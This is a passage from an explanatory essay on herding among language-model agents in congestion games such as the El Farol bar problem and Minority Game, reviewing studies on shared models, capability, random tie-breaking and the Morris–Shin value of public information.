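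The agents in this example hold different strategies, yet three quarters of them act alike because they have learned from the same result. The excess also grows in proportion to the group. With 1,001 agents, about 250 too many would choose the same side. If each agent tossed a coin instead, the standard deviation of the number choosing a given side would be only about 16.

Coin tossers do not coordinate, so a group can beat them if its members' choices tend to offset one another. In *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues describe this in terms of a crowd that uses one strategy and an "anticrowd" that uses its exact opposite. Varied strategies help when they produce crowds and anticrowds of similar size. If six agents use a strategy and six use its opposite, their choices cancel out whatever the record shows. If ten use the strategy and two use its opposite,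 the total swings by eight.

Whether they do so depends mainly on the number of possible records per agent, 2ᴹ/N. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reports that when each agent holds two strategies, the swings are smallest at a ratio of about 0.34. Below that ratio, too many agents use the same or similar strategies and form crowds. Far above it, agents rarely share a strategy, so they behave almost independently and the result approaches that of coin tosses.

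All of this can happen even when the record is false. Yeung and Zhang report that the size of the swings hardly changes if all agents read the same random string instead of the real history. In this game, the agents' choices become linked because they all read the same signal, even when it contains no information about the past.

Challet and Zhang also tried a form of natural selection, repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank over time when a copy could differ from the original in one of its strategies. With perfect copies, the population filled up with clones of a single successful player, which led to "tremendous waste". In the basic game, players that changed strategy more often tended to win less, which resembles the action bias that Maini and colleagues found.

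The benefit of a longer memory in the Minority Game may not carry over to language-model agents. Agents in the game draw their strategies at random, and a longer memory gives them a larger pool to draw from, so two strategies are less likely to match. Copies of one language model do not draw their reasoning from such a pool, and they may read ten rounds of history as similarly as they read three.

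### How correlation widens the swings

To calculate how much it matters if agents tend to act alike, let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i goes and 0 if it stays. Each agent goes with probability p, and every pair of agents has the same action correlation ρ. Total attendance is A = X₁ + … + X_N.

- The variance of one agent's choice is p(1 − p).
- The covariance of two agents' choices is ρp(1 − p), by the definition of correlation.
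- The variance of a sum is the sum of the N variances plus the N(N − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders.

Therefore

Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the bar, N = 100 and p = 0.6, so average attendance is 60 whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Action correlation ρ | Variance of attendance | Standard deviation |
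|---|---|---|
| −1/99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 143 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 499 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 49.0 |

A correlation of 0.2 between any two agents would be hard to notice, but across 100 agents it makes attendance vary more than four times as much as independent choice does. The first row shows the ideal case, in which exactly 60 agents go every week, though not always the same 60. Groups in the Minority Game that do better than coin tosses are slightly closer to this ideal.

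Adding more agents also does little to reduce the variation when their choices are correlated. With independent choices, the standard deviation falls from 4.9% of the group at 100 agents to 0.5% at 10,000. With ρ = 0.2, it falls only from 22.3% to 21.9%. The operator of a power grid or network that serves thousands of similar agents therefore cannot rely on their demands averaging out.

When average demand equals capacity, correlation mainly makes overloads larger. More than 60 people come in about 46% of weeks when choices are independent, and in about 49% when ρ = 0.2, if attendance roughly follows a bell curve. But the chance that more than 70 people come rises from 1.5% to about 32%. A study that counts only how often overload occurs could miss most of this effect.

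### What random choice would achieve

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models in very small versions of the problem. Their baseline agents each request a place with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N is the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each agent requests the place with probability 1/3, and overload occurs if more than one does.

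- Nobody goes: (2/3)³ = 8/27
- Exactly one goes: 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27

The remaining probability is 7/27, so random agents overload the system in 25.9% of rounds. With four agents and two places, each agent requests a place with probability 1/2. Overload then requires three or four requests, which happens with probability 4/16 + 1/16 = 31.25%.

This rate is a reference point, not a minimum. Agents could avoid overload completely by never going, but then the places would stay empty.

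### Three or four language-model agents

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agent instances in total. The prompt gave each agent the number of players, the capacity and usually the attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds. Agents could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away when attendance exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Most agents also received a personality description of one or two sentences.

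With three agents and one place, the personality made a very large difference. All the language-model groups in this table used larger models.

| Group | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random, probability 1/3 | 25.9% |
| Random, probability 1/2 | 50.0% |
| Risk-averse | 25.0% |
| Contrarian | 70.0% |
| Trend-follower | 81.0% |
| Optimist | 89.0% |

With four agents and two places, groups that used larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds. Groups that used smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Both figures are far above the random baseline of 31.25%.

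Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlated choices by agents that reason alike, but their numbers point more towards agents asking too often. An overload takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least 3 × 0.725 ≈ 2.2 requests per round for two places. Correlation alone cannot produce this rate, because if average demand had matched capacity, at most two thirds of rounds could have been overloaded, however strongly the choices were correlated. Four independent agents would produce the larger models' overload rate if each requested a place 74% of the time, and the smaller models' rate if each did so 64% of the time.

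Their measure of diversity fits this reading. It runs from 1, when all agents' choices are perfectly correlated, to the number of agents, when they are uncorrelated. The groups of three optimists scored about 2.98 out of 3, while the coin-tossing control scored 2.80. Mori and Johnson warn that the score can be high even when agents behave almost identically. If all three go in nearly every round, the score depends only on how their rare absences line up. In some runs, the code also flipped 15% of choices at random, which would make those absences look independent.

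The bar often stayed overcrowded, although the agents could read the recent attendance. Optimists were told to expect that it "won't be too crowded", and they apparently kept going after repeated evidence that it was. This outcome differs from the one in Arthur's argument, where a shared forecast that everyone acts on should fill the bar one week and empty it soon after.

The payoffs give agents another reason to go more often than the baseline does. In the game with four agents, going is rewarded if at most one of the other three goes, and staying is rewarded only if all three go. If every agent goes with the same probability q, the two choices have equal expected payoffs when (1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)² = q³, which gives q ≈ 0.65. At this Nash equilibrium, overload occurs in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than with the smaller models. With three agents and one place, the equilibrium is q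 = 1/2, and overload occurs in 50% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson's prompts told agents to maximise their own payoff, so the C/N baseline measures them against a goal they were not given. It is still the right comparison for an operator who wants to avoid overload, but the gap between the smaller models and the baseline may come from the incentives rather than poor reasoning. The larger models overloaded the system more often than self-interested agents would in equilibrium.

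The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain for reasons that Mori and Johnson acknowledge. The runs varied group size, capacity, personalities and the method of adding randomness along with model size, and the two overload rates have no confidence intervals. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted all agents into three clusters by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs with four players fell into one cluster, whose members contributed to an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. If overload occurred in 72.5% of rounds, with at least three of four agents taking part each time, the average should be at least 54%.

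The paper describes the clusters of agents as "tribes". Nearly half the agents requested a place in about 85% of rounds, while a quarter did so in only 20% and often went without a place for dozens of rounds. No cluster behaved like the random baseline. However, the agents never communicated or chose a group. The clusters partly reflect the assigned personalities, since 58% of risk-averse agents ended up among those that rarely requested a place.

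### Forecasts from a string of digits

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a version closer to Arthur's idea of a forecast. Seven agents used small language models with at most 410 million parameters. Each read a string of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit. Ordinary code then added up the probabilities the model gave to every figure within capacity. In the simplest version with real models, that sum was the probability that the agent requested a place.

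When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, overload was lowest in the set-up where each agent chose independently at random with probability C/N, out of the five Johnson compared. With more places, groups that combined different models with learning from past results had almost no overload, partly because some places went unused. In one of these set-ups, average demand stayed at three or four even when there was room for more.

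Small changes to the problem can also change how a group fails. Before running their bar game with ten agents, Ilami and Heydari set the capacity at 70% and described going to the bar as the attractive default, to avoid a different failure in which all the agents stayed at home. These settings made attendance swing up and down, much as Arthur's argument suggests. The result therefore shows that language-model agents can behave this way, but not how often they would under other descriptions of the same problem.

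### Twenty agents that could talk

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated a group that came much closer to using a bar well. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, they placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, and could message nearby agents. In all ten runs, the number inside rose to about 12 and then tended to settle slightly above that.

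This does not contradict the argument about shared forecasts, because several conditions the argument depends on were missing. The agents had no attendance record to forecast from. Only those inside the bar learned from the prompt whether it was comfortable, and they did not learn how many others were there. Since each agent moved one square at a time, the whole group could not enter or leave at once. An agent near the door could leave and relieve the crowding before those further inside reached the exit.

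Agents inside the bar did respond to crowding, staying where they were in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed put in 39.0% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret the outside agents' behavior as waiting for room, but the prompt did not tell these agents that the bar was full, and no messages passed between them and the agents inside. The bar usually became crowded late in a run, so the agents still outside by then may have been those inclined to stay put anyway.

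The agents also went to the bar for social reasons. The prompt gave them no task or payoff, but most headed for the bar, often after gathering in groups and inviting others. When the researchers changed the word "bar" to "library", the agents tended to enter without gathering first. Agents that had already spent a long time in the bar were more likely to stay when it became crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for the others.

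These motives may explain why attendance settled above the comfortable level, since an agent that enjoys company has a reason to put up with a crowd. They also make 12 a less meaningful target, because Takata and colleagues' agents may have preferred to stay in an overcrowded bar, whereas a person in Arthur's problem would have been better off at home.

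## Whether using the same model, or a stronger one, makes herding worse

Several agents may crowd onto the same road because they read the same report, because they run the same model, or because their models are capable enough that each agent works out the same answer on its own. A designer needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy. Varying the reports would help with the first cause, and mixing models would help with the second. If capability is the cause, upgrading every agent to a better model could make the crowding worse.

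An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the experiment changes | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Whether all agents read one report or each reads a different one | The model |
| Same model | Whether the group consists of copies of one model or of different models of similar strength | The report |
| Greater capability | Whether the copies run a strong model or a weak one | The report and the number of copies |

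Action correlation is a better measure to compare than overloads, because agents that ask for a place too often also cause overloads. The causes may also interact. For example, copies of one model might choose alike only when they read the same report, so a complete experiment would test every combination of causes.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) kept a shared record fixed and added a number to each agent's prompt, using either the same number for the whole group or a different one for each member. Mori and Johnson compared larger models with smaller ones, but other settings changed at the same time.

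### Copies of one model and pairs of different models

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether sharing a model matters. The study asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some participants could give any valid answer, some earned a reward only if their answer matched a partner's, and others only if it differed. People were paired with other people, and models with other models. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer, in percent.

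| What earned the reward | People | Different models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14 | 36 | 58 |
| Matching answers | 31 | 52 | 72 |
| Different answers | 4 | 8 | 27 |

When rewarded for differing, copies of one model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 8% for pairs of different models. Both kinds of pair read the same question, so shared data cannot explain the gap. Different models still agreed twice as often as people did, which suggests that mixing models removes much, but not all, of the problem.

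The copies did respond to the reward, since they agreed less often than when any answer would do. In their written reasoning, many models looked for obscure answers, but a copy that reasons the same way can arrive at the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement by only about two percentage points.

The results for individual models don't show a clear effect of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its copy 12% of the time when it should have differed, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 42% of the time. But a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters also matched its copy only 12% of the time, compared with 21% for one with 70 billion. The experiment used models from 2025 and had no repeated rounds. It also allowed many possible answers, which makes it much easier to differ than when commuters choose between two roads.

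### Where matching pays and where differing pays

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games. The prompt told each agent that the other player ran the same model. In the two-player games, each agent had 2 to 10 possible actions and stated a probability for each. The researchers calculated the expected payoff from these probabilities, so the agents did not have to randomize themselves. A pair scores 0 if it does as well as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (one in which both players use the same strategy), 1 for the best possible joint result and −1 for the worst.

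Copies of the same model did well when matching actions was rewarded. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where players earn most by cooperating but risk a loss if the other player does not. In the game that rewarded different actions, several models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because their copies put most of their probability on the same action.

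The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewarded different actions, which is surprising because two agents with the same information should not be able to score that high. If each independently chooses one of two actions with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Tossing fair coins reaches this maximum, and scores 0 if both ways of differing earn the same reward. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this limit for any number of agents and options, and it holds for every model.

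A score near 1 therefore requires some difference between the two agents' prompts, probably that one agent played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A capable model could then apply a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action". Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the agents had no player index to break the tie, which is hard to reconcile with either their procedure or this score.

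Size did not predict the score among the 11 openly available models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between these models and the commercial ones may reflect a difference in capability, but the providers' own software and the number of trials also differed.

The good results with one partner may also not hold in larger groups. In games with two teams, two actions and four to six agents in total, most of the open models scored below 0 when agents had to avoid crowding a resource. With three actions, scores fell below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers did not test the commercial models in these games because of the cost.

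### When a better model stops paying

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) asked how much a frontier model, one of the strongest available, is worth when many competitors use it too. They mixed agents using a frontier model with "secondary" agents using a weaker one in the repeated Minority Game. In each round, agents on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. The frontier advantage is the frontier agents' average payoff minus the secondary agents' average payoff.

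The analysis uses three quantities:

- **Crowd exploitability, ε:** After a given record of past winners, the secondary agents lean towards one side, say A. Each chooses A with probability ½ + ε.
- **Model reliability, q:** A frontier agent recognises this lean and chooses side B with probability q. Otherwise it chooses A.
- **Frontier share, f:** This is the fraction of all agents that run the frontier model.

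To find which side will be more crowded, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1.

1. The average choice of a secondary agent is (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε.
2. The average choice of a frontier agent is (1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1).
3. Weighting each by its share gives the average for the whole population: D(f) = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While D is positive, A is more crowded, so the frontier agents are right to choose B. Once D is negative, they have made B the crowded side. The change happens where D is zero, so that 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f. Solving for f gives

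f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The table shows the expected result among 1,000 agents if frontier agents always follow the same rule.

| Frontier agents | On side A | On side B | Frontier payoff | Secondary payoff | Frontier advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 560 | 440 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 | – | – | – |
| 500 | 400 | 600 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

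The herding prediction is that, in a large population, the frontier model's advantage abruptly becomes an equally large disadvantage once more than 25% of agents use it.

Under the other prediction, which Chong and colleagues call sharing, the frontier agents divide themselves between the sides as well as the game allows. With 500 frontier agents, 300 secondary agents choose A and 200 choose B. Side B stays less crowded as long as fewer than 300 frontier agents join it. If nearly 300 do and the other 200 or so choose A, frontier agents earn about 0.2 on average and secondary agents lose 0.2. The frontier advantage is 2ε/f = 0.4, and it stays positive however many agents adopt the frontier model, as long as some secondary agents remain.

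The two predictions also differ on how a better model changes the outcome beyond the threshold. With sharing, the payoff no longer depends on q, because there are already enough frontier agents to fill the less crowded side. With herding, a higher q makes the outcome worse for frontier agents. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.2 and increases their loss beyond it from 0.6 to 0.8 per round.

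### A pilot with eleven agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions with groups of 11 agents. In each mixed group, one, two, three or six agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two other groups each used only one of the models. Each agent read which side had won the last three rounds, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. The prompt left out which models the other agents ran. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50.

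The researchers estimated ε as 0.039 from a group made up only of Flash-Lite agents, and q as 0.737 from a single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents. These values put the threshold at 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.474) ≈ 0.14. The researchers then calculated what each prediction implies for a group of 11, in which chance turns the sudden switch into a gradual decline.

| Pro agents | Share | Measured advantage | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
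|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

With six Pro agents, the two predictions have opposite signs, and the measured loss of 0.33 is close to the herding prediction. The results for two and three agents also fit herding much better than sharing. A single Pro agent has nobody to share with, so the two predictions are the same. It still lost 0.13 points per round, but its Flash-Lite opponents lost more.

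The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13 by the researchers' measure, very close to the predicted 0.14. The match is weak evidence, because sampling error alone could have put the prediction anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25.

The measured advantages are also uncertain. The researchers ran each group with one, two or three Pro agents only three times, and the group with six only twice, which gave −0.25 and −0.41. The +0.11 advantage for a single Pro agent has a standard error of 0.13, so that agent may have had no advantage. All the results come from one pair of models and one prompt.

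### Did the stronger agents read the crowd?

The last column of the table shows that the Pro agents would have lost almost as much with a shared rule that had nothing to do with the crowd. Suppose all six usually choose whichever side won two rounds ago. When they all do so, they are a majority of the 11 agents, so they lose whichever side the other five choose. The herding prediction, however, assumes that the Pro agents notice which way the Flash-Lite agents lean.

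In a direct check, Pro agents chose against the crowd's lean in 54% of cases (confidence interval 51% to 58%). Herding would produce 60%, and a rule that ignores the crowd would produce 50%. The agents also had little lean to read. In a simulation of the same size, a crowd with no lean still produced an average estimate of ε = 0.022, more than half the measured value.

This makes q harder to interpret as a measure of capability. Chong and colleagues estimated it from how predictable the Pro agent's choices were after each record, whether or not those choices opposed the crowd. An agent that consistently followed a useless rule would also get a high q. The pilot therefore gives better evidence that the Pro agents followed a common rule than that the rule was clever.

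### Why private random numbers did not help

If frontier agents lose because they act alike, each could replace some of its choices with a private coin toss. Let r be the fraction it replaces. The strength of its lean then falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). For the frontier agents to regain a positive payoff beyond the threshold, r must exceed

r*(f) = 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.8 and half the agents using the frontier model, r must be above two thirds. The required rate rises with the share of agents using the model, so no fixed rate works for every share. A lone frontier agent that tosses coins just loses its advantage. With the pilot's estimates and six Pro agents out of 11, the formula for large populations gives a rate of about 86%. The highest possible payoff would then be below 0.07 per round, so nearly all the benefit of the model would be gone.

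In the pilot, Chong and colleagues gave every agent a new private random number each round and told them they could use it in any way or ignore it. The action correlation among Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. The frontier advantage did not return. It fell from +0.11 to −0.04 with one Pro agent. With six, it went from −0.33 to −0.24, but the −0.24 comes from a single run.

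The agents mostly did not use the number to randomize their choices. They could have done so by choosing A only when the number was below one half. An agent that ignored the number would match this rule half the time. Pro agents matched it in 58% of calls, which implies that they followed it in only about a sixth of their choices. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their written reasons but matched the rule in only 52% of calls.

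The line about the number may also have changed the agents' reasoning in other ways, because the Pro agents became less predictable than their limited use of the number can explain. The Flash-Lite agents received numbers too, and an all-Flash-Lite group did slightly better than before, so giving numbers only to the Pro agents would have been a cleaner test.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) suggests why optional random numbers have so little effect. Foster told six models to choose between two options with stated odds, such as one in three. When the models reasoned in writing without a source of random numbers, they almost always chose the more likely option. With a tool that returned a random number, all six followed the odds closely, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

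But several models stopped using the random-number tool when they had to decide for themselves whether to be unpredictable. Foster tested this in a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Gemma 4 31B requested a random number in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. In a sample of its written reasoning, Gemma correctly calculated the odds it should use and then found a reason to pick one side, writing in one case, "But since I have to pick one". Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, used the tool in nearly every decision. Many agents can therefore follow a random number accurately, but they may not request one when invited to.

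### Scarce and abundant capacity

Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* studies seven agents that compete for between one and six places. It varies their capability by changing whether the agents use different models, whether they learn from past results, and whether they form groups. All the models are small, with 124 to 410 million parameters, so the paper does not compare weak models with strong ones.

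| Set-up | Overload with fewer than four places |
|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses with probability C/N (C places, N agents; calculated) | Lowest |
| Identical models that learn (calculated) | Highest |
| Different models without learning | Moderate |
| Different models that learn | High |
| Different models that learn and form groups | Lower than without groups |

With four or more places, the last two set-ups do best instead. Johnson finds the same crossover in groups of 11 and 15, when there are places for about half the agents.

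The paper's explanation is that the agents sort themselves into two opposing groups of about three, plus one agent on its own. If each group acts as one, demand varies less (3² + 3² + 1² = 19) than when all seven agents move together (7² = 49). A group of three exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four.

There is also a simpler explanation. The language models do not know the capacity or the number of agents. Let P be a model's forecast probability that demand will stay within capacity. In the set-ups with learning, an agent requests a place with probability pP + (1 − p)(1 − P), where p runs from 1 for an agent that follows the forecast to 0 for one that does the opposite. The seven starting values of p are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If all the models made the same forecast, two agents whose values of p add up to 1 would have request probabilities that also add up to 1.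 Average demand would therefore start at 3.5, whatever the forecast and however many places there were.

The coin tossers at the top of the table have an advantage because their probability of C/N matches average demand to capacity. The next table compares them with seven agents that always toss a fair coin, which also gives an average demand of 3.5.

| Places | Overload with probability C/N | Overload with a fair coin |
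|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse with three places and better with four, so they reproduce the crossover without any language model. Much of Johnson's result may therefore come from average demand staying near half the group, whatever the capacity. That is useful to know for simple devices that cannot be told the capacity, but it is little evidence about agents that can read the capacity in their prompt.

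The comparison of identical and different models is also easy to misread, because the coin tossers are labelled "identical" even though they choose independently and use no language model. Among the set-ups with learning, the one with identical models has the most overload when places are scarce, because all seven agents can move together. This agrees with the evidence that sharing a model makes it harder for agents to choose differently.

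Scarcity also affects newer and larger models. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared, self-refilling reserve, and prompted each agent to protect its own supply. Groups using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 preserved the reserve when their combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, groups using each of the three models drew too much and left less for later rounds. No group mixed models, so the experiment cannot show whether different models would have shared the reserve better.

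### Sameness and capability

The evidence that sharing a model makes agents choose alike is stronger than the evidence that greater capability does. Ballestero and colleagues directly compared pairs of the same model with pairs of different models and found a large difference. The games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* are consistent with this result, but they include no mixed pairs.

But sharing a model does not always cause herding. In the Minority Game pilot, 11 Flash-Lite agents all ran one model and read one record, yet their action correlation was zero. They lost 0.26 points per round, about the same as the 0.25 that 11 coin tossers would lose. The other single-model group, 11 Pro agents, had a correlation of 0.16 and lost 0.40 points per round. With 11 agents, a correlation of 0.16 makes the variance of the result 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of coin tosses, and the measured ratio was 2.59.

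Chong and colleagues attribute the Pro agents' loss to their shared model rather than its strength. Their single-model groups give some reason to doubt this, because the agents in each group shared a model and only those using the stronger model herded. But the comparison covers just three runs with Flash-Lite and two with Pro, and the models may differ in more than capability.

The two-player games seem to suggest the opposite, since the strongest models were among the best at choosing different actions from each other. One possible explanation is that a more capable model applies a rule more consistently. This would help if the rule assigned different actions to Player 1 and Player 2, but it would do harm if the rule sent every agent to the same side. The agents in the Minority Game had no such labels, and although they could have used their different personal records to split up, they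 apparently did not. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

Studies of different models also suggest that capability contributes to herding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found in a trading experiment that capability predicted correlated behaviour, but sharing a developer did not.

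Chong and colleagues propose replacing the frontier agents with the same number of agents running a middle-tier model. If six of these agents among 11 lost as much as six Pro agents did, the frontier model's extra capability could not be the cause. A further test would use six equally strong models from different developers. If they split between the sides in situations where six copies of Pro had herded, that would point to the shared model as the cause of the herding.

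## When agreement steadies a system and when a false signal misleads everyone

When agents all pick the same road or bar, they overcrowd it. In other settings, reacting the same way can help. Suppose ten traders read a report that a share selling for $100 is worth $120. If all ten buy, the price reaches $120 sooner than if half of them sell. But if the report is wrong and the share is worth only $90, their purchases push the price further from its value.

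### Why agents give a public signal extra weight

Economists have also studied this problem. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) analysed a large group of agents that each want to choose an action close to both an unknown quantity θ and the actions of the others. For example, a trader who plans to resell a share cares about both what it is worth and what others will pay for it.

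Each agent has two pieces of information:

- The public signal y = θ + η, which every agent reads. Its error η has variance 1/α.
- A private signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, which only agent i sees. Its error εᵢ has variance 1/β and is independent of everyone else's.

The precisions α and β are large when errors are small. A number r between 0 and 1 measures how much the agents care about matching one another. The best action for agent i is

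aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā)

where Eᵢ is what agent i expects and ā is the average action. An agent with r = 0 only estimates θ, and gives the public signal the weight α/(α + β). When agents also want to match, the equilibrium weight rises to α/(α + β(1 − r)). With α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the weight is 1/1.5, or two thirds, instead of one half.

To see where the extra weight comes from, suppose the public signal is 120 and one agent's private signal is 100.

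1. The agent's best estimate of θ is 110, halfway between the signals.
2. It expects the others' private signals to centre on 110 too. They have all read 120 as well, so it expects their estimates to average 115.
3. To come closer to them, it moves from 110 to 112.5.
4. The others reason in the same way and also move towards 120, so the agent moves a little further. The adjustments end at about 113.3, which is two thirds of the way from 100 to 120.

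Although no agent makes a mistake here, a public signal that is 30 too high now makes the group's average action 20 too high, compared with 15 if each agent had just estimated θ. The private errors cancel out in a large group, so the average is off only because of the public error, which every agent shares. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same tendency in a wider class of economies, where the wish to match also makes the total more volatile.

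Agents that want to differ from one another have the opposite incentive. In Morris and Shin's model, they lean towards their private signals, because those vary from agent to agent. If the public and private signals are equally precise and the wish to differ has strength 0.5, the public signal gets only two fifths of the total weight. Commuters on congested roads would have the same reason to discount a public report, but they would need other information to rely on instead.

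### When a public signal does more harm than good

Agents can give a public signal too much weight and still be better off with it. Morris and Shin measure the harm by the average squared distance between the agents' actions and θ, which is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

In the example with α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, this is about 0.56. It would be 0.50 if the agents weighted the two signals equally, and 1 if they had no public signal. The agents therefore gain much more from having the public signal than they lose by giving it too much weight.

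A very imprecise public signal can do harm, however. The next table keeps β at 1 and raises r to 0.75.

| Precision of the public signal, α | Weight the agents give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that for plausible values the model supports central banks publishing more, although some readers had taken it as a reason to publish less. Making the public signal more precise increases the error only if r is above one half and α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression never exceeds one eighth, so for this to happen the public signal's error variance would have to be more than eight times that of a private signal. Such a gap is unlikely because central banks spend far more on data than any single trader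 does. A public signal as precise as a private one always leaves the agents better off than no public signal.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that they depend on errors being independent. In their counterexample, part of the error in each private signal is common to all agents, as when a mistaken belief has become conventional wisdom. The central bank can publish its most precise estimate, which contains some of the same error, or a noisier estimate free of it. With r = 0.5 and one choice of the other values, the more precise estimate has half the error variance, but the agents' average squared error is higher with it, at about 0.39 compared with 0.35. Svensson prefers a case in which the bank is less exposed to the common error, where the precise estimate is clearly better and gives an average squared error of 0.20.

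This exception may matter more for language-model agents than for people. Ten copies of one model could each read a different document and still make the same kind of mistake, so their private estimates would not be independent.

Svensson's reassurance also depends on judging each agent's action separately. For a price or a total demand, only the average action matters, and errors in the private signals largely cancel in an average. Suppose ten agents have equally precise public and private signals. If they ignore the public signal, the squared error of their average action is 0.10. If they give it a weight of two thirds, the error rises to about 0.46. Morris and Shin calculate that the best weight on the public signal for the average is α/(α + nβ), or one eleventh for ten agents.

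### Corrections and residuals

Ross and colleagues separate the useful part of a shared reaction from the rest in a study of language-model traders. Let F be the true value of an asset, P its price and G = F − P the gap between them. They split the order that agent i places in round t, positive for buying and negative for selling, into two parts:

aᵢ,ₜ = λᵢGₜ₋₁ + eᵢ,ₜ

The corrective part, λᵢGₜ₋₁, pushes the price towards the true value. λᵢ is the slope of a line fitted to the agent's orders, and measures how strongly the agent reacts to the gap. The residual eᵢ,ₜ is the part of the order that the line doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, an agent with λ = 1.5 buys 30 shares because of the gap. If it actually buys 34, the residual is 4.

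For N agents whose residuals have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average residual is

Var(ē) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the attendance formula from the bar problem, applied to an average instead of a total. Adding agents shrinks only the first term and leaves ρσ² unchanged.

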